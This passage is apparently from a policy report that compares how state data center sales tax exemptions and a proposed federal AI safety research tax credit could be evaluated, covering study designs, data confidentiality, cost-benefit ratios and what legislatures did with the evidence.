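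Researchers could also compare profitable cloud companies, which benefit from the write-off immediately, with loss-making developers, which must wait. If the write-off increased investment, the cloud companies' purchases should have grown faster after July 2025 than their earlier plans implied. Researchers would have to count rented chips separately, because the developers often rent from the cloud companies.

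## Measuring whether a safety credit changed what developers do

Researchers could estimate the effect of Georgia's data center exemption by comparing places with and without an exemption. A federal safety credit would not allow this comparison. It might have only ten claimants, all of them would become eligible on the same day, and the companies that did not qualify would look very different from those that did.

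Safety staffing is also changing without a credit. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 604 people working full time on technical AI safety, while an earlier model of the field's growth had predicted 484. Evaluators who used that prediction as their baseline would have attributed the other 120 jobs, 25 percent more than predicted, to a new subsidy, although no such subsidy existed (author's calculation).

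Staff numbers can also fall for reasons unrelated to tax. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, the same week that the lead writer of its safety reports resigned. A 25 percent credit might add 12 or 13 people to a team of 100, at the demand elasticity of 0.5 used earlier, so losing four people would hide about a third of the increase.

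### Comparing companies that qualify with companies that do not

Much of the best evidence on research tax credits comes from changes in who can claim them. In August 2008, the United Kingdom raised the staff limit for its more generous research relief from 249 employees to 499 and doubled the limits on sales and assets. A company with 400 employees could then deduct £175 from its taxable profit for every £100 it spent on research, up from £125. Larger companies could deduct £130.

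Guceri and Liu (2017), in *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D*, compared 247 companies with 250 to 499 employees to 335 larger ones, before and after the reform. They estimated the effect as the difference between the two groups' changes, a method called difference-in-differences. Research spending rose 26.4 percent at the smaller companies relative to the larger ones. Each pound of forgone tax produced about £1.30 of extra research at companies taxed at 28 percent and about 80 pence at those taxed at 21 percent.

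The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the reform. To check, Guceri and Liu pretended that the reform had happened in each year from 2003 to 2007, and none of the five tests found a statistically significant effect. But the margin of error on the 2007 test was about 23 points either way (author's calculation from the published standard error), so even with 582 companies, they could not rule out an earlier gap between the groups as large as the reform's estimated effect.

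A safety credit would give evaluators much less to work with. If only American developers could claim it, the comparison group would be companies such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on a scale up to 4.3, gives Anthropic 2.66 and Mistral 0.33. There is little reason to think their safety teams would have grown at the same rate without the credit.

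One well-matched comparison company would not be enough either. If ten developers get the credit and one does not, the one without it has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 percent, of growing slowest by luck alone. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that chance is below 5 percent, so no result from such a comparison could qualify.

Evaluators could instead compare safety staff with other researchers at the same developer. Both groups work in the same booming industry, but the credit is partly meant to move people from one group to the other, and each move would count twice. If 30 of a developer's 500 other researchers joined a safety team of 50, safety staff would grow by 60 percent and the other group would shrink by 6 percent, so the credit would appear to have an effect of 66 percentage points (author's illustration). That error is tolerable. A more serious problem is that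 new laws, the White House accord and public scandals push safety hiring up or down without affecting other research jobs, and evaluators would mistake those changes for effects of the credit.

### Comparing companies on either side of a limit

Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020), in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, studied the same British reform by comparing companies just below and just above its new asset limit of €86 million. A company with €85 million of assets is much like one with €87 million, except that it is more likely to qualify. If research spending jumps at €86 million, the relief is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

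Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied 5,888 companies with assets between €61 million and €111 million. Companies just below the limit spent about £60,000 a year more on research than those just above it, a large effect next to the sample's average of £74,000 before the change. When they tested false limits at every whole million from €71 million to €101 million, the difference was largest at the real one. They conclude that the relief more than doubled research spending among companies below the limit and raised their patenting by about 60 percent.

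This is much larger than Guceri and Liu's 26.4 percent, partly because the samples differ. Only 259 of the 5,888 companies had done any research in the three years before the change, so a company starting from nothing could add a lot to the total. Guceri and Liu included only companies that did research both before and after the reform. The leading frontier developers all do some safety research already, so the lower figure is the better guide.

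Comparing companies just above and below a size limit doesn't work with ten claimants. Suppose a credit covers developers with more than $500 million of annual revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue in March 2026 was about 48 times that amount, so comparing it with a start-up just below the limit would not show the credit's effect. A safety credit should still copy one precaution from Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, who sorted companies by their 2007 assets, recorded before the new limits took effect, so that no company could have reduced its reported assets to qualify.

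### Looking for companies that stop at the base

If a credit's value changes sharply at some level of spending, companies tend to cluster at that level, and researchers can measure the effect from the size of the cluster. Canada's research credit for small companies becomes less generous above a spending limit, and Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe show in their *Online Appendix* (2019) that an unusual number of companies spend close to that limit. Chinese companies also clustered at the research thresholds that Chen, Liu and colleagues studied.

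A cluster of developers just above the credit's threshold could be revealing, even though ten developers are too few to form a smooth distribution. One version of the credit pays on all of a developer's safety spending once that spending exceeds last year's. Suppose that, without the credit, each developer's spending would be equally likely to change by anything from a 20 percent fall to a 60 percent rise. Each developer would then have a 2.5 percent chance of finishing 0 to 2 percent above last year's figure, and the chance of at least three of the ten doing so would be about 1 in 600 (author's calculation). Three such results would be good evidence that developers were adjusting their spending to collect the credit, but they would not show how much research the credit bought.

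An incremental credit with a fixed base makes spending above the base cheaper, so a developer that had planned to spend slightly less than the base may find it worthwhile to spend well above it. Evaluators would therefore expect a gap in the distribution of spending around the base, not a cluster, but ten data points are too few to show it.

### Letting developers in at different times

Congress could create its own comparison group by giving the credit to five developers, drawn by lot, two years before the other five. With a random draw, the two groups should differ only by luck and by the credit. The trouble is the amount of luck. Suppose that the change in a developer's safety staff over the period typically differs from the average by 30 percentage points (a standard deviation of 30), for reasons that have nothing to do with the credit. The difference between two groups of five then has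 a standard error of

30 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 19 points

For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be about 3.2 times as large, or 61 points. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of developers and for a standard deviation of 15 (author's calculation).

| Developers in the trial | Smallest effect likely to show, standard deviation of 30 | Standard deviation of 15 |
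|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 points | 30 points |
| 20 | 40 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 24 points | 12 points |
| 200 | 12 points | 6 points |

A 25 percent credit would probably raise safety staffing by about 12 percent, so a trial with ten developers would usually find no statistically significant effect even if the credit worked. A trial that small would reliably detect an effect only if the credit increased safety staff by more than half. The evaluator should explain this before the trial, because opponents could otherwise present a null result as proof that the credit failed.

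Staggered entry would also give developers in the second group a reason to postpone hiring until they qualified, which would make the credit look more effective than it was. Those developers would lose researchers to the first group as well. If five researchers left a waiting developer for one that already had the credit, the gap between their headcounts would widen by ten, although the country had gained no jobs (author's illustration).

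A lottery among projects avoids the problem of having too few companies to compare. Developers would register safety projects before starting them, and the government would pick half at random to earn the credit. Suppose the ten developers register 200 projects. If 95 of the 100 chosen projects go ahead and 70 of the other 100 do, the credit caused 25 of the 95 to go ahead, a but-for share of 26 percent. The margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 10 points (author's calculation), so an effect of that size would be distinguishable from chance.

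Developers could still distort the result. One might drop an unchosen project and move its researchers to a chosen one, leaving its total safety research unchanged. Another might register projects it never meant to carry out. Alongside the lottery, evaluators would have to check each developer's total safety staff and compute, and that check would again be limited by the small number of developers.

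With only ten claimants, evaluators can read every developer's internal budgets and hiring plans. If a developer's plans from before the bill existed included 150 safety staff and it now employs 169, the difference of 19 is a first estimate of the credit's effect. Plans in such a fast-growing industry are often wrong by more than that, so evaluators should ask why each number changed. Combining a project lottery with the old plans is probably the best possible approach.

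### Applying the research credit results to a few large companies

Suppose Haykel's hypothetical developer, Matrix, spends $40 million on safety research and then receives a 25 percent credit on all of it, including any research it adds. Guceri and Liu's results imply that a 1 percent fall in the cost of research raises spending by about 1.6 percent. Matrix would then spend $16 million more and the credit would cost $14 million, or about $1.14 of additional research per public dollar. If a 1 percent fall in cost raised spending by 0.5 percent instead, Matrix would spend $5 million more and the credit would cost $11.25 million, or 44 cents of additional research per public dollar (author's calculation).

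The lower figure seems more likely for frontier developers. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the large effects they found to small companies that had trouble raising money, and they found stronger responses in industries where that is common. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) found that when Canada changed the eligibility rules for its credit in 2004, research spending rose 17 percent among eligible companies. The increase was larger at companies that owed no tax and so took the credit as a cash refund. OpenAI also makes a loss, but it can raise billions of dollars from investors, so a refund would not let it do research it could not otherwise afford.

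The British reform also helped a few hundred medium-sized companies, which employed too small a share of researchers to raise pay across the market. A safety credit would reach most of the largest employers of safety researchers at once, so more of its value would go into higher salaries.

One Canadian result may apply better to safety credits. The credit raised spending on research contracts more than spending on researchers' wages. A developer can sign a contract faster than build a team, so a credit that covers outside testing might show results sooner, if the testers can find staff.

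### Staff and spending

All of these methods need data, and developers publish very little of it. The Future of Life Institute asked nine of them how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety teams. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight safety teams and projects without saying how many people worked on them.

Outside counts of safety staff depend heavily on definitions. The 2025 count gives OpenAI 15 technical safety researchers and Google DeepMind 30. The estimate of 373 safety staff at four developers, which Mint published in March 2026, includes temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. If an evaluator used the narrow count for the year before a credit and the broad one for the year after, the credit would appear to have caused a large increase in safety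 staff even if hiring had not changed.

Job advertisements are public and frequent but a weak substitute for hiring data. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research of all kinds made up 12 percent of open jobs at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in early March, but they warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

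Their figures also show that, over the previous year, the share of open jobs in sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Hiring salespeople lowers safety's share of a developer's workforce even if the developer does just as much safety work, so evaluators should compare safety staff with research staff rather than with the whole workforce.

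Spending on safety is even harder to find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit foundation would invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, with "AI resilience" as a core area. AI resilience covers independent testing, industry standards and safety research, but the foundation's investments also cover health, and OpenAI did not say how much each area would get. A developer could also count grants like these as a substitute for research inside the company, so evaluators should record the two separately.

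Staff numbers and spending don't show whether researchers had what they needed to do the work. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that when OpenAI closed its superalignment team, it said it would integrate the group "more deeply across its research efforts". A count of job titles might have shown no change that week, even though the team's leaders had left.

Safety compute captures some of what a headcount misses, including research done by AI agents. It can rise in absolute terms while falling as a share of a developer's total compute. If a hypothetical developer's total grows from 100 units to 1,000 and safety's share falls from 5 to 3 percent, safety research gets six times as much compute. The share matters more if safety gets harder as models become more capable, an effect that θ represents in Jensen and colleagues' model. Like headcount, compute measures effort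 rather than what researchers learned.

### Findings, tests and incidents

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could measure more than spending because companies file patents. To check that the relief had not just produced worthless patents, they weighted each one by the number of countries in which the company sought protection and by how often later patents cited it. Safety research has no equivalent measure, because developers can publish weak papers and keep important findings secret.

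Developers also control much of what outsiders can publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their model reports include about outside testing. OpenAI also requires its approval before testers publish results from the period before a release. If a credit paid for better testing that found more dangerous abilities, the number of published findings could fall.

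Test results are closer to what the public cares about, but the tests and the models both change. Google DeepMind said it had slightly modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests and before release, and that the summary in the model's documentation did not mention this. The published scores therefore belong to a slightly different model from the one people use. The Future of Life Institute's grades are a poor substitute, because its reviewers choose their own weights and the 2026 edition added two indicators to the 35 it kept. Evaluators would do better to run the same unpublished tests on the released version of every model each year, before and after the credit begins. Even then, a model may score better because its developer improved it in other ways.

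A safety credit is supposed to reduce incidents, but incident counts can be the most misleading measure of whether it did. Suppose a developer has 20 serious incidents a year, detects a quarter of them and reports those five. The credit pays for better safeguards and monitoring, and the next year the developer has 12 incidents, detects three-quarters of them and reports nine (author's illustration). Reported incidents would almost double while real ones fell by 40 percent. OpenAI now uses an AI system to monitor its internal coding agents, and a developer that did this for the first time would see the same effect. An evaluator therefore needs to know how thoroughly each developer looked for incidents. The worst accidents may also be so rare that ten companies would have none during the life of a credit, whether or not it worked.

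Safety staff and compute are the only measures likely to change within two or three years, so evaluators should rely mostly on them to judge what the credit caused. Tests and incidents are more useful for identifying developers whose reported safety work has grown while their models have become more dangerous.

### The confidentiality trap

A credit with few claimants can be impossible to evaluate even when the tax authority has perfect records. According to the 2025 study that Justice and Shepherd wrote for the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, Georgia's 2022 study had no tax data because too few companies had claimed the credit to meet the IRS minimum for publishing totals. Since 2024, a state law has required such evaluations to estimate forgone revenue and return on investment, but that requirement does not help if disclosure rules withhold the data.

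In 2009, Utah's legislature repealed the requirement to report tax-exempt purchases, partly because the reports had been unreliable, and told the state tax commission to publish annual estimates instead. The commission says it cannot produce these estimates for exemptions that only a few companies use, including the one for data center equipment, according to the Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *Mystery price tag* (2026).

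Such rules exist because a published total can reveal roughly how much a single taxpayer claimed. Suppose ten developers claim $80 million of safety credits, and two of them account for $70 million. Either of those two could subtract its own claim from the total and estimate the other's to within $10 million.

Giving researchers private access to tax records does not solve the problem when there are few claimants. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used confidential British tax returns in a data laboratory run by the tax authority, which set a minimum number of companies for each point on their graphs. They could meet that rule by grouping thousands of companies into wide bands, but with ten developers, even two bands might each contain too few companies.

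Requiring recipients to consent to publication, as suggested earlier for data center subsidies, would also work for a federal credit. American federal law keeps tax returns confidential, but taxpayers can agree to the release of their own information. Congress could also require developers to send the same figures directly to a department other than the Treasury, so that the evaluation would not depend on tax records. Companies that value secrecy more than the credit could decline it.

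The credit should not rely on reports that state laws already require. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from making AI companies publish safety plans and tests or report incidents. If Congress passed it, an evaluation that used California's disclosures would lose its data partway through.

### A data clause

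A federal credit could include terms like these (author's own drafting):

(a) Before its first claim, a developer shall file quarterly figures for its safety staff, other research staff, safety compute and total compute, as this Act defines them, for the three years before this bill was published. It shall also file the budgets and hiring plans that its board or investors received in those years.

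(b) The developer shall file the same figures every year with the Department of Commerce, separately from its tax return.

(c) By claiming the credit, the developer consents to the publication within six months, under its own name, of the amount it received and the size of its safety and research staff. The Department shall publish the developer's compute figures after two years.

(d) The Department shall appoint an independent evaluator. The developer shall give the evaluator its project records, unredacted safety findings and the released version of each model. The evaluator may publish conclusions about a single developer but shall withhold details that would help someone cause serious harm.

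(e) The developer shall report every incident that meets the Department's published definition and describe the monitoring it had in place during the year.

(f) Before the Treasury pays the first credit, the evaluator shall publish its methods and the smallest effect those methods could detect. It shall publish results every two years, with margins of error.

(g) The Treasury shall pay no credit to a developer whose reports are late or incomplete. A developer that knowingly files a false report shall repay that year's credit with interest.

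## Weighing the result and deciding what to do

A legislature that knows exactly what a subsidy caused still has to decide what to do. Georgia's exemption caused about 30 percent of the state's data center activity in 2025 and cost the state budget about $290 million. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much people gained and whose gains the state counts.

### The marginal value of public funds

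The marginal value of public funds is the benefit to a policy's recipients divided by its net cost to the government. If a state gives its residents $100 million in cash and nobody changes their behaviour, the ratio is 1, a useful benchmark.

Companies saved $474.2 million in Georgia sales tax in 2025. The $331.9 million they saved on projects they would have built in the state anyway was all gain. They gained less from the other $142.3 million, which they saved on projects they would not otherwise have built there. Suppose the exemption saves a company $10 million, but Georgia is otherwise $9 million more expensive for it than Tennessee. It gains only $1 million by choosing Georgia. If Georgia were only $1 million more expensive, it would gain $9 million. If these cost differences are spread evenly from zero to the full saving, companies gain half the saving on average, or about $71.1 million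 in total.

The net cost is the $331.9 million that Georgia would otherwise have collected, less the $41.5 million of other state taxes that the additional projects generated. The ratio is therefore

(331.9 + 71.1) / (331.9 − 41.5) = 403.0 / 290.4 ≈ 1.4

Companies gained about $1.40 for each dollar the state gave up (author's calculation). The ratio would be 1 if the exemption had attracted no activity and 2.1 if it had caused half of the activity.

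Virginia's ratio looks better, mostly because of the but-for share its auditors assume. According to Heckt's *JLARC: Data center tax break accounts for 60% of Virginia's incentive spending*, JLARC cut that share in November 2026 from between 90 and 100 percent to about 50 percent, after a statistical analysis of exemptions across the country. JLARC found that companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025, and that the activity the exemption attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

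JLARC subtracted one from the other to get a gap of $632.1 million, which includes tax that Virginia could never have collected. At a 50 percent but-for share, the net cost was about $226 million a year and the ratio was 2.7. At Georgia's 30 percent share, the ratio would be 1.5, close to Georgia's 1.4 (author's calculation).

Although the ratio is 1.4, most of the gain leaves Georgia, because shareholders in Amazon or Microsoft live all over the world. If Georgians own 3 percent of the companies, roughly the state's share of the US population, they receive 3 percent of the shareholders' gain. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts also attributes $774.4 million of wages and other labour income in 2025 to the exemption, but workers gain only the part they would not have earned in another job. The table divides different groups' gains by the same net cost of $290.4 million (author's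 calculation).

| Whose gains count | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All the companies' owners | $403 million | 1.4 |
| Georgia owners only | $12 million | 0.04 |
| Georgia owners and workers, if 10% of pay is a gain | $90 million | 0.3 |
| Georgia owners and workers, if 50% of pay is a gain | $399 million | 1.4 |

Residents break even only if about 36 percent of the pay is a true gain. That seems unlikely while builders are short of electricians, since most of these workers could have found other projects. The table leaves out local governments, which roughly break even at a 30 percent share. It also leaves out any rise in electricity bills, which would reduce residents' gains.

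### Displacement

Georgia's figures also don't count what other states lose. Displacement occurs when a subsidy moves activity between places without adding to the total. Suppose that 80 percent of the activity Georgia attracted would otherwise have gone to other states. Georgia gains 10,146 jobs at a net cost of about $28,600 each. The country gains only 2,029 jobs, and the other states lose $33.2 million of tax revenue, so the national cost is about $159,000 per job (author's illustration, assuming that the other states charge similar taxes and also exempt the equipment).

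States may offer data centers sales tax exemptions even when all the states would be better off if none did. Suppose Ohio and Indiana have ten data centers each. Each data center brings its state $3 million in wages and other taxes, and owes $1 million in sales tax unless it is exempt. If only one state offers the exemption, it draws four data centers from the other. The table shows Ohio's benefit in each case (author's illustration).

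| | Indiana taxes | Indiana exempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio taxes | $40 million | $24 million |
| Ohio exempts | $42 million | $30 million |

Ohio gains by offering an exemption whether or not Indiana does, and the same is true for Indiana, so both offer one. Each ends up with $30 million instead of the $40 million it would have had if neither did, and the companies keep the difference.

*Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) compared places that won a company through a subsidy deal with the runners-up for the same deal. Employment in the company's industry rose by roughly 1,500 jobs in the winning places, but the study found no strong evidence of wider economic growth. The sample covers many industries, and most of the deals promised far more permanent jobs per dollar than a data center does, so wider benefits from data centers seem even less likely.

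The fall in Minnesota's but-for share suggests that competition also weakens each state's exemption. Heckt reports that Ellen Miller, JLARC's chief economic analyst, told Virginia lawmakers the exemption may also matter less in future because companies now worry more about finding enough power and a community that will accept them.

Business groups argue that a state that withdraws its exemption will lose investment to its neighbours. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts the possible loss at $20.4 billion in one scenario and $6.8 billion in another, according to WVXU's *Voters pushed back on data centers* (2026). WVXU describes the scenarios as tax breaks of 75 and 25 percent, but they make more sense as but-for shares, the percentages of investment that would not have happened without the exemption. Companies that used the exemption reported investing $27.2 billion in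 Ohio in 2025, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*, and the two losses are exactly 75 and 25 percent of that.

On this reading, the Chamber tested two assumptions about the share but did not estimate it. Ohio gave up about 2 cents of tax for each dollar of investment it gained if the share is 75 percent, and about 17 cents if it is 25 percent (author's calculation). In either case, the investment goes "elsewhere", mostly to other states, so the country loses much less than Ohio does.

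Congress could stop the competition without waiting for any state to act. Senator Bernie Moreno has introduced a bill that would tax data centers on the full value of any incentive they receive from a state or local government, according to Mayer Brown. If Georgia waived $10 million of sales tax, the company would owe $10 million to the Treasury, so Georgia would have no reason to offer the exemption. The bill would also cancel incentives that attract data centers the country would not otherwise have.

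A state can also withdraw a subsidy more safely when its rivals do. In October 2026, after other states had begun to restrict data centers, Virginia delegate Vivian Watts told colleagues, "We have leverage we never had before," according to Radio IQ's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (2026).

### What a lower risk of disaster is worth

A state can count the jobs and tax revenue that a data center exemption produces. The main benefit of a safety credit is a lower chance of harm, which doesn't appear in any budget, so an evaluator has to put a value on it.

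Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers use as the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, this comes to $5,000 per person a year, or about 5 percent of GDP. Spending that much makes sense only if it removes the whole risk, and if it would remove only a fifth, the most worth spending is about 1 percent of GDP. Jones also built a fuller economic model, which justified spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases he tried, even with no weight given to future generations.

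In a March 2025 draft, Jones compared AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He notes that many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that large. The Covid response shows that the country will pay a great deal to avoid mass deaths, but it is a weaker guide to safety spending. Officials could count Covid deaths and see whether a measure reduced them, while nobody has measured how much an extra safety researcher reduces the risk from AI.

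One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion. A 25 percent credit on every safety salary at ten developers, each with 200 safety staff paid $1 million, would cost about $560 million (author's calculation). Jones's result therefore supports spending hundreds of times more than this credit would cost, but it cannot show that the credit is a good way to spend $560 million.

An evaluator can instead ask how much an additional researcher would have to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe to repay the public cost. If a catastrophe killed all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million per life. The table shows the earlier estimates of public cost divided by that loss (author's calculation).

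| Form of credit | Public cost per additional researcher, per year | Cut in the chance of catastrophe that repays it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of salaries above a fixed base | $250,000 | 1 in 13.6 billion |
| 25% of every salary | $2.25 million | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 25% of every salary, with few researchers available | $14.8 million | 1 in 230 million |

Almost any useful research would pass these tests. But an equally small effect in the wrong direction would make the credit very harmful. If a compute subsidy raised the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million, the expected loss would be $340 million, more than Georgia's exemption cost its budget in a year. Checking whether subsidised work also makes models more capable is therefore more informative for officials than refining the estimate of how many people the credit added. Even if an evaluator can say only that a $56 million credit added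 between 5 and 45 researchers, the credit would repay its cost at the low end if those five together cut the risk by about 1 in 60 million.

A legislator who distrusts such tiny probabilities can judge the subsidy by ordinary harms instead. Each additional researcher costs the public $2.25 million a year, which is worth spending if the researcher prevents one death every four or five years. The threshold is lower if the developer's gain also counts. If a subsidy covers 25 percent of a $1 million salary, it leads to an extra hire only when the researcher is worth between $750,000 and $1 million to the company, or about $875,000 on average. The public has to gain only the remaining $125,000 for the hire to be worth its full cost (author's calculation, ignoring higher pay and the cost of raising taxes).

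A hiring subsidy can draw researchers away from other employers, just as a data center subsidy can draw data centers away from other states. If half of the additional researchers came from independent testers or universities, the cost of each researcher the country gained would double, from $2.25 million to $4.5 million. Counting only local benefits overstates the gain from a data center, because Georgia's total includes jobs that Tennessee lost, but it understates the gain from safety research, because most of the people a safer AI system protects live outside the United States.

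A good result on these tests doesn't by itself justify a credit, because another policy might reduce the risk by the same amount for less. A mandate would cost taxpayers little, and funding outside testing or the training of new researchers could add more safety work per dollar. A legislature should compare the credit with those options before comparing it with doing nothing.

### The questions in a formal review

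The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, published a guide to this kind of comparison in 2012, *Tax Expenditures: Background and Evaluation Criteria and Questions*. Its criteria cover five matters:

- whether the tax break has a clear purpose and achieves it
- whether it is good policy even if it does, meaning fair, efficient and simple to run
- how it relates to other federal programs with the same aim
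- what it does to the budget
- who should evaluate it, when, and with what data

Reviewers can make it too easy for a subsidy to meet its purpose. Minnesota's Tax Expenditure Review Commission approved an objective for the state's data center exemption of creating jobs in the construction and data center industries, without saying how many, so one job would be enough. Georgia's auditor concluded that the state's exemption had met its purpose of encouraging data centers to locate there, although 70 percent of them would have come without it. Reviewers could better test a specific purpose, such as "500 additional permanent jobs at a net cost of no more than $100,000 each."

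According to Justice and Shepherd, Minnesota law requires reviewers to compare the tax break with a direct spending program with the same aim, and to estimate how far the state could lower its tax rates if it collected the money. They estimated that each dollar of forgone revenue added $0.98 of value to Minnesota's economy, compared with $1.19 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on public services. Virginia's auditors compare incentives with each other, and Heckt reports that they often found better returns from grants, including those for semiconductor manufacturing.

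Washington state's auditors, whose committee is also called JLARC, ask who benefits from a tax break, how much they have saved, how it affects state revenue, and whether other states offer it, according to their *2026 tax preference performance reviews*. State law also requires the auditor to recommend what the legislature should do. If companies can qualify for a tax break in more than one way, reviewers need to examine each way, as Georgia's overlapping computer exemption shows.

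The choice of reviewer can matter as much as the questions, because an agency whose job is to attract companies has little reason to conclude that they would have come without incentives. Indiana's legislature asked whether each of its data center incentives benefits the state, and the Indiana Finance Authority answered in December 2026 with a report that it wrote with the state's economic development agency. *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks* (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026) says the report largely defends the incentives but takes no position on whether to keep them. The two agencies argue that much of the investment would not have come without the tax breaks, but they admit that they cannot yet measure the industry's overall effect on the state's finances.

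### What governments did with the evidence

Washington's auditor gave the clearest advice, recommending that the state let its exemption for urban data centers expire because it had produced no new ones. According to the Washington State Legislature's review, the companies that used it saved $42.4 million and reported adding 53 family-wage jobs and supporting nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. The savings come to about $800,000 per family-wage job (author's calculation).

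The legislature had already narrowed the exemption. *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* (Plautz, 2026) reports that a law Governor Bob Ferguson signed that spring stopped operators, starting July 1, from using the exemption to replace or refurbish old servers. New data centers still qualify. This change makes sense if companies rarely move an existing site to save tax on new servers. The auditor expects even less new construction under the narrower terms, because a company that builds in an urban county can no longer count on buying its later servers tax-free. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA Gov. Ferguson pushes to end data center tax break*, Ferguson said in November 2026 that he would propose ending the last exemption for new data centers in the next two-year budget, and his office expects this to raise more than $25 million a year.

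Minnesota also changed its law before its review was ready. The legislature ended the sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity on July 1, 2025, and Justice and Shepherd delivered their evaluation that December. In January 2026, three members of the review commission favoured continuing the equipment exemption, two favoured repealing it and nobody chose to modify it, according to the Minnesota Legislative Budget Office's *Data Center Equipment Exemption* (2026). Four members rated whether the benefit justified the cost, and two of them strongly disagreed that it did.

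The evaluation gives a reason to modify the exemption. From 2022 to 2024, Minnesota gave up about $252 million in tax revenue, and Justice and Shepherd recorded no effect on construction in those years (author's calculation from their figures). The state was paying for decisions companies had made years earlier, perhaps partly because it had promised them 20 years of tax-free equipment. Breaking that promise would save money now but make companies value the state's next promise less. Closing the exemption only to new applicants would keep the promise, but the state would go on losing revenue for many more years.

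Virginia kept its exemption but added an electricity tax on the same companies. The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, lasts until June 2028 and can raise at most $600 million a year, according to Wingfield. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year will pay about $9.6 million. If it holds $2 billion of equipment and replaces a fifth of it each year, the exemption saves it about $21 million a year at the state's 5.3 percent rate, so the tax offsets nearly half of that saving (author's illustration).

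Unlike repeal, the electricity tax lets Virginia keep its agreements with companies and gives operators a reason to use less power. Delegate Terry Austin cited the agreements as a reason to prefer the tax, Radio IQ reports. But the tax falls on data centers that came because of the exemption as well as those that would have come anyway. The cap also weakens it, because the state collects nothing on industry use above about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant load of about 6,200 megawatts (author's calculation).

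The budget compromise that created the tax also set up a legislative review of the exemption. Its members have until December 15, 2026, to recommend ways to raise money directly from the data center industry, according to WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers begin data center tax exemption review*. Senator Louise Lucas, who wants to end the exemption, said at their October meeting that they still lacked the information to recommend anything substantial. Two weeks later JLARC presented its 50 percent estimate, and Lucas used it to argue that Virginia no longer needs the exemption. The same estimate could support her opponents, because it means the state could lose half its data center activity over time.

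Ohio paused its data center tax exemption for new applicants on cost alone. In 2024 the state forecast that the exemption would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion, according to CBS News' *Ohio suspends data center tax break*. Governor Mike DeWine, who had vetoed a repeal in 2025, told officials in May 2026 to stop considering new requests while lawmakers studied the industry. The pause was still in force in November, and a Senate bill would end new awards from October 2027, according to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026). Governor-elect Amy Acton wants to go further by halting construction of new data centers unless they meet conditions such as covering their own costs.

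A pause is easy to reverse, which suits a state that lacks good evidence. But Ohio's pause does not cover the largest recipients. WVXU reports that earlier contracts let Amazon, Meta and Google use the exemption at any facility they build in the state until at least 2055. The pause therefore mainly affects newcomers.

Indiana has the same problem, and some of its exemptions last even longer. Most run for 25 to 50 years, and Amazon received a 50-year exemption for a campus it announced in 2024. Smith and Bonilla Muñiz report that Amazon's exemptions rose from $50.5 million in 2024 to $561 million in 2025, and several other projects have not yet begun to report purchases.

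The Texas repeal bill that most senators support would end existing exemptions on the day it takes effect and reject pending applications, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation*. Repeal would recover far more money than a freeze like Ohio's, because companies that have already built would start paying tax on their replacement servers. It would also hurt companies that built in Texas expecting the exemption to last. A compromise would be to honour existing exemptions for one more five-year equipment cycle, then apply the ordinary tax.
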